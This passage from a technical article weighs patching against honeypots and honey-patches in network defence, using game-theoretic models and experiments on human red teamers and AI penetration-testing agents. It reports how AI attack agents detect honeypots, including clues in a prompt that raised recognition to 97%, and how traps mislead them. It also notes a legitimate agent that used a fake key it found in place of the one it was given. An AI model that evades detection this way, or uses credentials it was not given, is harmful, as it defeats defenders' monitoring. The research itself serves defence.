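| Defence | Defender's average payoff | Versions used |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most profitable version | −5.87 | 1 |
| All versions equally likely | −1.66 | 17 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | −1.26 | 11 |

Most of the improvement comes from randomising at all. The equilibrium improves on the other randomised defence by only 0.40, about half the variation reported across runs for either one, though with it the team also does not have to maintain six of the versions.

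The comparison makes version-switching look better than it is. In the simulation, the four newest flaws have no official patch, yet several of the 17 versions honey-patch three of them. A defender with the code to do that could permanently close all three and honey-patch any it chose. None of the versions covers the fourth flaw, so an attacker with that exploit always succeeds.

The attacker's costs are also questionable. Araujo and colleagues base the cost of an exploit on the CVSS exploitability score, which is higher for easier attacks. As a result, a difficult attack on the encryption library OpenSSL has a lower base cost (2.1) than an easy one (3.7).

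The payoffs in this game include a deployment cost, but Araujo and colleagues set it equal for every version and add no penalty for switching between them. A defender that drew versions independently from the average equilibrium mix would have to change the software nearly nine times out of ten. A team that had to test each new build might do better with three or four versions, or with longer intervals between changes.

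### The capture-the-flag study

In *Using Deception in Markov Game to Understand Adversarial Behaviors* (2022), Bhambri, Chauhan and colleagues tested honey-patches on people experienced in finding and exploiting flaws. They ran 18 sessions and paid each participant $50. Participants attacked three small C programs, with copies of all three to study, and tried to read a "flag", a string of text that only a successful exploit could reach.

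For each session, the researchers randomly matched the programs with three conditions: no defence, a filter, or a honey-patch. The filter used Snort to search network traffic for code commonly found in exploits. A participant who exploited a honey-patched program got a fake flag.

| Program | No defence, real flag | Snort, real flag | Honey-patch, real flag | Honey-patch, fake flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
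| Backup | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Sampleak | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Exploit-market | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The Snort filter barely helped, as participants took 11 real flags in 16 attempts against it and 13 in 17 with no defence. They took none in 18 attempts against honey-patches, and nobody who got a fake flag realised it was fake until the researchers revealed the trick. After one session ended, a participant who had by then learned of the trap managed to escape from it.

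In six of those 18 attempts, the participant found no working exploit, so only 12 tested the trap. It worked in all 12, but a trap that fails 22% of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of working 12 times in a row.

#### Putting the observations into the game

Bhambri and colleagues also model the contest as a zero-sum Markov game, another name for a stochastic game. A state records how many real and fake flags the attacker holds. At each stage, the defender can honey-patch one of the remaining flaws or do nothing, and the attacker can exploit one or do nothing. The defender's value for a pair of actions is:

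> *Q*(*s*, *d*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *d*, *a*) + γ Σ *T*(*s*, *d*, *a*, *s*′) × *V*(*s*′)

Here *R* is the immediate payoff when the defender plays *d* and the attacker plays *a* in state *s*, and *T* is the probability of moving to state *s*′. *V* is the highest average payoff the defender can guarantee from that state by randomising. γ sets how much future stages count.

The sessions changed *T*. An expert had assumed that an attacker would take the real flag from any unprotected program 75% of the time, and that an attacker targeting a honey-patched program would have a 40% chance of getting caught and a 40% chance of taking the real flag anyway. The updated model uses different rates for each program. Attackers take the real flags from the three programs 100%, 43% and 40% of the time when they are unprotected, and the honey-patches trap attackers 100%, 50% and 60% of the time. Some of these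 inputs do not match the table of results, which implies that the two harder programs lose their flags 67% and 60% of the time when unprotected.

The new inputs hardly changed the advice. With γ at 0.95, the probability of honey-patching Backup first rose from 46% to 50%, while the probability for Sampleak rose from 8% to 10% and for Exploit-market fell from 8% to 5%. The defender's expected payoff fell slightly in the early stages, so the expert had been a little too optimistic.

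#### Did deception beat patching?

The paper concludes that deception is the best defence against targeted attacks and outperforms patching and blocking network requests. The experiment supports the comparison with one kind of blocking, but it did not test an ordinary patch. A correct patch would also have kept the real flags safe in all 18 attempts.

The game does not settle the matter either, because its payoffs already favour deception. With one flaw left, the defender's payoffs are:

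| | No defence | Honey-patch |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker does nothing** | 0 | −3 |
| **Attacker exploits the flaw** | −5.9 | 2.9 |

The defender loses 3 by deploying a honey-patch, gains 5.9 by trapping an attacker, and loses 5.9 if an attack succeeds. The defender's best plan is to honey-patch half the time, which guarantees an average payoff of −1.5. The rest of the time, the defender leaves a known flaw open because the game does not include an ordinary patch.

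If it did, at a price of *p*, the defender could guarantee a payoff of −*p* by always patching. This would be better than −1.5 if *p* were below 1.5, but worse if *p* were 3, the price of a honey-patch. If trapping an attacker earned nothing beyond preventing the loss, the honey-patch would have no advantage even at equal prices. The conclusion therefore depends on what the defender gains by watching an intruder, which the experiment did not measure.

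Participants also had to attack the programs in a fixed order, so the study could not show whether attackers who expect honey-patches would choose other targets. The researchers had switched off standard protections against memory attacks, and the programs lacked the ordinary users and heavy traffic of a hospital's web server. Chauhan, a lead author of the paper, was more cautious in a thesis on the same experiments, reporting that honey-patches beat Snort by a wide margin but concluding that their drawbacks outweigh their advantages.

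### A third action in the budget

To add honey-patches to the defender's problem from the introduction, let *w*ᵢ be 1 if the defender honey-patches vulnerability *i* and 0 if not. Let *g*ᵢ be the extra cost over an ordinary patch, and let *F* be the shared cost of the containers, proxy and monitoring. The budget becomes:

> Σ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ (*c*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ)*w*ᵢ + *F* + Σ *h*ₜ*y*ₜ ≤ *B*
>
> with *x*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ ≤ 1 for every vulnerability

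The defender pays *F* only if it uses at least one honey-patch. On the attack graph, a honey-patch replaces the real step with a fake one that looks the same.

Honey-patching a host in the twelve-host network removes a target and adds a trap, so a honey-patch is worth as much as a patch and a honeypot together. The earlier plan used six cheap patches and nine honeypots, at a cost of 15 units. If the defender replaces the six patches with honey-patches, only three separate honeypots are needed for the attacker to again face fifteen apparently vulnerable machines, nine of them traps. This plan costs 9 units plus the extra cost of the honey-patches, so it is cheaper if that extra cost, including *F*, is below 6 units. The six expensive hosts still aren't worth repairing.

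The saving depends on the attacker mistaking honey-patched hosts for vulnerable ones. If the attacker can recognise every honey-patched host, it ignores them and chooses among six vulnerable machines and three honeypots. The attacker then expects a payoff of 4 from an attack, whereas the original nine honeypots would still have deterred it.

Honey-patches also hide information from an attacker with a zero-day, although they cannot stop the zero-day itself. With ordinary patches, the attacker can scan the network to learn which machines are real and get a guaranteed payoff of 9. Suppose each honey-patch costs half a unit more than a patch and *F* is negligible. The same 15 units then buy six honey-patches and six honeypots. The attacker can no longer tell which machines are real, and its payoff falls to 4.

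The best candidates for these patches are servers that many attackers probe, such as a hospital's public web server, provided the team can modify the software and has time to study what it records. Medical scanners are poor candidates if only the manufacturer can change their code. Office PCs are difficult because an attack on a browser arrives through an employee's own session, so redirecting that session to a honeypot would redirect the employee too. An ordinary patch and a separate fake PC make more sense for those machines.

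## Testing the honeypot assumptions on human and AI attackers

A honeypot, unlike a patch, works only if the attacker reacts to it in the right way, so an allocation with many honeypots usually relies on four assumptions:

- Attackers touch honeypots about as often as similar real hosts.
- They cannot cheaply tell the two apart.
- Contact with a honeypot stops them, or at least slows them down.
- Knowing that a network has honeypots may keep them away.

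Researchers have tested these assumptions on professional hackers and, more recently, on AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out an attack.

### Red teamers in the Tularosa study

Red teamers are professionals who attack networks with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. In the Tularosa study, 139 of them each spent a day attacking a separate copy of the same simulated network. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the results for 123 of them in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*.

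The network had 50 real machines, and about half of the participants also faced 50 decoys. The decoys responded to network scans almost exactly as real machines did, but no exploit worked on them. The researchers warned some participants in both groups that there might be deception on the network. EternalBlue, listed in the table, is a well-known Windows exploit that worked on several of the real machines.

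| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported (average) | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue alerts on real machines (average) | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Decoys chosen as exploit targets (average) | – | – | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Participants who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |
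| Minutes before first contact with a decoy | – | – | 20.6 | 11.7 |

The results support the first two assumptions. Half of the machines were decoys, and 52% of the commands that included a machine's address targeted a decoy, close to the 50% expected from random choice. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys. But participants had only a day, and over half said such a job normally takes a week or more. With more time, they might have recognised more decoys.

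The decoys slowed people down but didn't stop them. Participants who faced decoys aimed commands at about 23 real machines on average, compared with 32 for the others, and reported far fewer successes. Nobody was defending the network, so touching a decoy had no consequences. But every participant who faced decoys set off an alert, even if only by scanning a decoy, before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine, so a defender who responded immediately might have stopped them all.

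People who received the warning touched a decoy sooner, apparently because they went looking for the deception, and aimed more exploits at decoys. They were less likely to try logging in to one, and they made the least progress against real machines. Zhu and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that awareness of deception made attackers slower to act. Consistent with this, attackers took an average of 175 minutes to aim their first exploit at a real machine with a warning and 129 without, although the difference was not statistically significant.

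The warning had no statistically significant effect on a network without decoys, so the study does not show that a bluff works by itself. The study also provides little evidence about deterrence, because the researchers paid participants to attack and a decoy only wasted their time. In the twelve-host network, deterring an attacker who loses so little to a decoy took nine honeypots per unpatched host, but the Tularosa network had only one decoy per real machine.

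Later modellers have used these results as inputs. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) sets attackers' scepticism at 0.4 without a warning and 0.6 with one, and assumes that the warning makes them engage less. The Tularosa data support that assumption for logins but not for exploits. The model sets scepticism at 0.3 for Moonraker, another controlled experiment, in which the attackers were computer specialists and the deception was inside individual machines.

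None of the Tularosa groups faced a better-patched network, so the study cannot show how many decoys a patch is worth.

### An AI agent with a few dollars to spend

In September 2026, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues tested an AI agent on a network of eight honeypots and twelve deliberately vulnerable machines (*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*). The agent used o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from January 2025, and could spend between $1 and $5 on the model in each run.

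Xie and colleagues compared three ways of choosing targets: picking them at random, giving each host an equal share of the budget, and using a scoring rule that favours hosts that look real and have severe flaws. They ran each method three times at every budget.

| Budget | Method | Real hosts compromised | Honeypots entered | Spent on honeypots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | Random | 0.33 | 38% | $0.12 |
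| | Equal shares | 0.33 | 63% | $0.23 |
| | Scoring rule | 0.33 | 33% | $0.12 |
| $3 | Random | 1.66 | 58% | $0.25 |
| | Equal shares | 1.66 | 63% | $0.23 |
| | Scoring rule | 2.33 | 41% | $0.16 |
| $5 | Random | 2.33 | 58% | $0.20 |
| | Equal shares | 3.00 | 63% | $0.23 |
| | Scoring rule | 3.66 | 58% | $0.18 |

The paper defines the entry rate as a share of the honeypots that survive an initial check, so the scoring rule's rates are not strictly comparable with the others.

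Honeypots made up 40% of the hosts, and the agent entered many of them, but they took less than 5% of a $5 budget. The initial check identified half of the honeypots and did not reject any real machines. A second check, after a break-in, identified all of them, although the test conditions made this easier than it might be elsewhere. With the second check, entering a honeypot cost the agent an average of 4 cents, compared with 50 cents for an agent that never checked.

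An alarm would have mattered much more. The agent could compromise at most four of the real machines. If it had tried hosts in random order and an alarm had ended the run at the first honeypot, it would have compromised an average of 4/9, or 0.44, real machines. Recognising half of the honeypots in advance would have raised this to 0.8, still far below the 3.66 it compromised when nobody responded. A stronger agent that could exploit all twelve real machines would average 1.3 if it recognised no honeypots and 2.4 if it recognised half.

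Recognition rates also depend on the agent's instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an AI penetration tester called Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots 19% of the time without special instructions and 97% of the time when its prompt included clues.

### Taking both the bait and the real target

To test whether language models fall for the same bait as people, Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3 showed 21 models 174 snapshots of file listings, web traffic and similar data, and asked which lines were worth attacking. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) reports that the models took the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human red teamers. When a model identified a trap in its reasoning, it still attacked the trap 73% of the time.

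The models attacked more traps than people did, but they also identified more of the real weaknesses (77.6%, compared with 44% for people). Traps attracted the models about as much as real weaknesses did, and attracted people slightly less than real weaknesses did. The models' higher rate of attacking traps therefore doesn't mean that a defender needs half as many honeypots against AI.

Deception reduced human red teamers' attacks on real weaknesses by 22%, but it had no statistically significant effect among the models, since a model could mark both the trap and the real weakness. This removes one of the benefits of honeypots against AI attackers, so Horizon3 recommends using honeypots to detect them and assuming that the real target is still under attack.

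The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, notes that each model answered a single prompt, with no tools or memory. The models faced no penalty for marking a line as suspicious, so a live agent might be more selective. hrbrmstr also notes a conflict with an experiment by the deception company Tracebit, which repeated the Tularosa study with AI attackers and found that telling an agent that decoys might be present sharply reduced its success. Nobody has yet established why the two results differ.

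Snehal Antani, Horizon3's chief executive, says in *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) that well-placed deception with a good response process can make AI attackers "completely obsolete". He accepts that a capable attacker may recognise the deception, and he also recommends patching and access limits.

Chee also describes tests of ten leading AI models by another security company, Ensign InfoSecurity. All ten broke into the test system, which Ensign called a trivial task, but at least half struggled to consistently steal login details and move between systems. For similar attackers, a modeller could assign a high probability of success to exploiting a known flaw at the entrance and lower probabilities to later steps. This makes patches at the entrance more valuable and may also favour honeypots deeper in the network, where an agent that keeps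 failing has to try more machines.

### A vendor's test of its own traps

Tracebit, which sells deception tools, published a test of its own technique in October 2026. *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* describes nine kinds of trap, including misleading documents, endless false leads and slow recovery tasks. The company tried them on seven AI models in a controlled Amazon cloud environment, with a two-hour limit per run. The comparison runs already had ordinary canaries, which are fake assets that raise an alarm.

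Townsend (2026), in *'Context Bombs' Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that in the most favourable results, the traps reduced attack success by 91% and raised the cost of a successful attack 23-fold. With all nine traps in place, OpenAI's Astra took almost nine times as long and completed less than half as many objectives.

One trap was a fake security report that labelled real targets as canaries. Some agents acted on the report and left exploitable systems alone. The trap is a low-effort version of the proposal by Rowe and colleagues to make real machines look like honeypots. But the report helped Astra reach its objectives sooner.

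Tracebit ran about ten tests per model and scenario, and excluded runs that ended in refusals, blocks by the model's provider or technical failures. It did not compare the traps with patching. If an attack costs $10 in model use, a 23-fold increase brings it to only $230, which would not deter a gang that expects a large ransom. The delay is useful mainly if someone responds to the canaries in the meantime.

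### Hardening with and without deception

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. Its test system was a mock database service with one weakness, a debugging page that leaked a real access key. A small AI model attacked the service in 60 sessions, 20 for each of its three versions.

| Version | Sessions in which the agent stole the records | Sessions in which the defence cut the agent off |
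|---|---|---|
| Leak open | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced with a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak accounted for all of the prevention, and the fake key added detection. This result was almost inevitable, because closing the only weakness left no attacks for the fake key to prevent. In a network with hundreds of open flaws, closing one would leave others to attack. The third version is also closer to a honey-patch than to a separate honeypot.

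The study includes no large test of decoys placed beside an open leak. In both exploratory sessions with such decoys, a somewhat bigger model ignored them, used the real key and took the records after six requests. An agent that already has a working route has no reason to explore, so a honeypot needs to be somewhere the attacker is likely to go.

Ghifiardi also found that legitimate AI agents can set off traps. One agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the fake one it found on the debugging page, and the defence cut it off. A hospital that gives AI agents access to its network should therefore expect more false alarms, and a temporary block would do less harm than a permanent one.

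### From recognition rates to a budget

The calculation in the twelve-host example, where the attacker recognised 60% of the honeypots, also works for other rates. If the attacker fails to recognise a share *e* of the honeypots, the defender needs 1.5/*e* honeypots for every unpatched host, and the expensive patches become worth buying when *e* falls below one half. The table gives the results for the measured rates.

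| Evidence | Honeypots recognised | Honeypots per unpatched host | Cheapest deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tularosa participants | Almost none | 1.5 | 6 patches and 9 honeypots, 15 units |
| Rouxii without clues | 19% | 1.9 | 6 patches and 12 honeypots, 18 units |
| Initial check by Xie and colleagues | 50% | 3 | 24 units, with or without the expensive patches |
| Rouxii with clues | 97% | 50 | 12 patches, 24 units |

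The rates come from different honeypots and attackers, so they give a range to test rather than a forecast. The two results for Rouxii are the most worrying, because a few lines of instructions that the defender never sees completely change the best plan. A defender who expects capable AI attackers should probably assume they will recognise at least half of standard honeypots.

An attacker's speed matters as much as its ability to recognize honeypots. Most of the models assume that an attacker tries one host at a time and stops at the first honeypot. An agent that attacks every host at once hits the honeypots and the real machines together. The first honeypot still raises an alarm, but the other eight in the 15-unit mix add little. The defender's loss then depends on how quickly the defender responds to the alarm. In a cloud test by Ghifiardi, an automatic system blocked a client about 0.3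 seconds after the client began logging in to a honeypot.

### A critical review of the models

Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, reviewed 80 papers and concluded that organisations rarely use game-theoretic models in practice. They did not count how many papers had tested a model on real data, because measuring the models' inputs is still an open problem. Zhu and colleagues found that researchers had tested most deception games only in simulations. The capture-the-flag study of honey-patches and Durkota and colleagues' survey of 45 people are exceptions.

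Collins and colleagues criticise modellers for often choosing payoffs without units or evidence. In one influential intrusion-detection game, for example, a false alarm is 20% as bad as a breach, with little justification. They also criticise most models for assuming that the defender knows how many attackers there are, what they can do and what they want. About three-quarters of models have only two players.

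The review recommends basing inputs on standards such as CVSS. This at least gives each number a source, but in the game by Sayed and colleagues, switching to a different CVSS version can change which flaw is most worth patching. The review is also an imperfect guide to recent work because its search for newer papers ended in 2022. It mentions only one Stackelberg model that divides resources between patching and honeypots.

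### Checking an allocation

A defender who has an allocation from a model can check it in four steps before spending the money:

1. Vary every doubtful input, alone and then in pairs. In the twelve-host network, neither a rise in the attacker's gain from 10 to 15 nor a 25% recognition rate changes which hosts to patch. Together, they make patching all twelve the cheapest deterrent.
2. Keep the plan fixed and change the attacker. Include one who chooses imperfectly, since a plan built for a perfectly rational attacker can do badly against quantal response.
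3. Compare the plan with simple alternatives that cost the same, such as spending everything on patches or placing honeypots at random. A complicated plan that barely beats them may not be worth maintaining.
4. Run a red team, put the measured rates into the model and solve it again.

The table applies the second and third steps to four ways of spending 15 units in the twelve-host network. It shows the average number of real hosts lost to each attacker. The attacker with a zero-day cannot tell patched machines from unpatched ones, and the last attacker finishes before anyone responds.

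| Plan | One attempt, only if worthwhile | One attempt regardless | One attempt with a zero-day | Every host at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 patches, 9 honeypots | 0 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 6 |
| 8 patches, 3 honeypots | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 9 patches, no honeypots | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| No patches, 15 honeypots | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 12 |

The original mix does well against attackers who make one attempt, but it loses twice as many hosts as patching alone if the attacker hits everything at once. Suppose every attacker is either the type in the first column or the type in the last. The original mix is then the best of the four plans if fewer than about 22% of attackers hit everything at once. Between 22% and 30%, the plan with eight patches is best, and above 30%, buying only patches is best. To use these thresholds, a defender only needs to judge which of the three ranges the real figure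 falls in.

The red team should attack four versions of an isolated copy of the network, with neither patches nor honeypots, only patches, only honeypots, and both. The Tularosa study did not vary patching, and Ghifiardi's main experiment had no group with only deception, so neither could measure how well patching and honeypots substitute for each other. The defender should warn half of the attackers about honeypots and record how often attackers touch and recognise the honeypots, how long the response takes, and how many real hosts they compromise in the meantime.

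Human red teams are expensive, but AI agents make repeated tests affordable. At $5 a run, the highest budget that Xie and colleagues used, 20 runs on each version would cost $400 in model use. Twenty runs is still a small sample, so even if no attack succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 16%.
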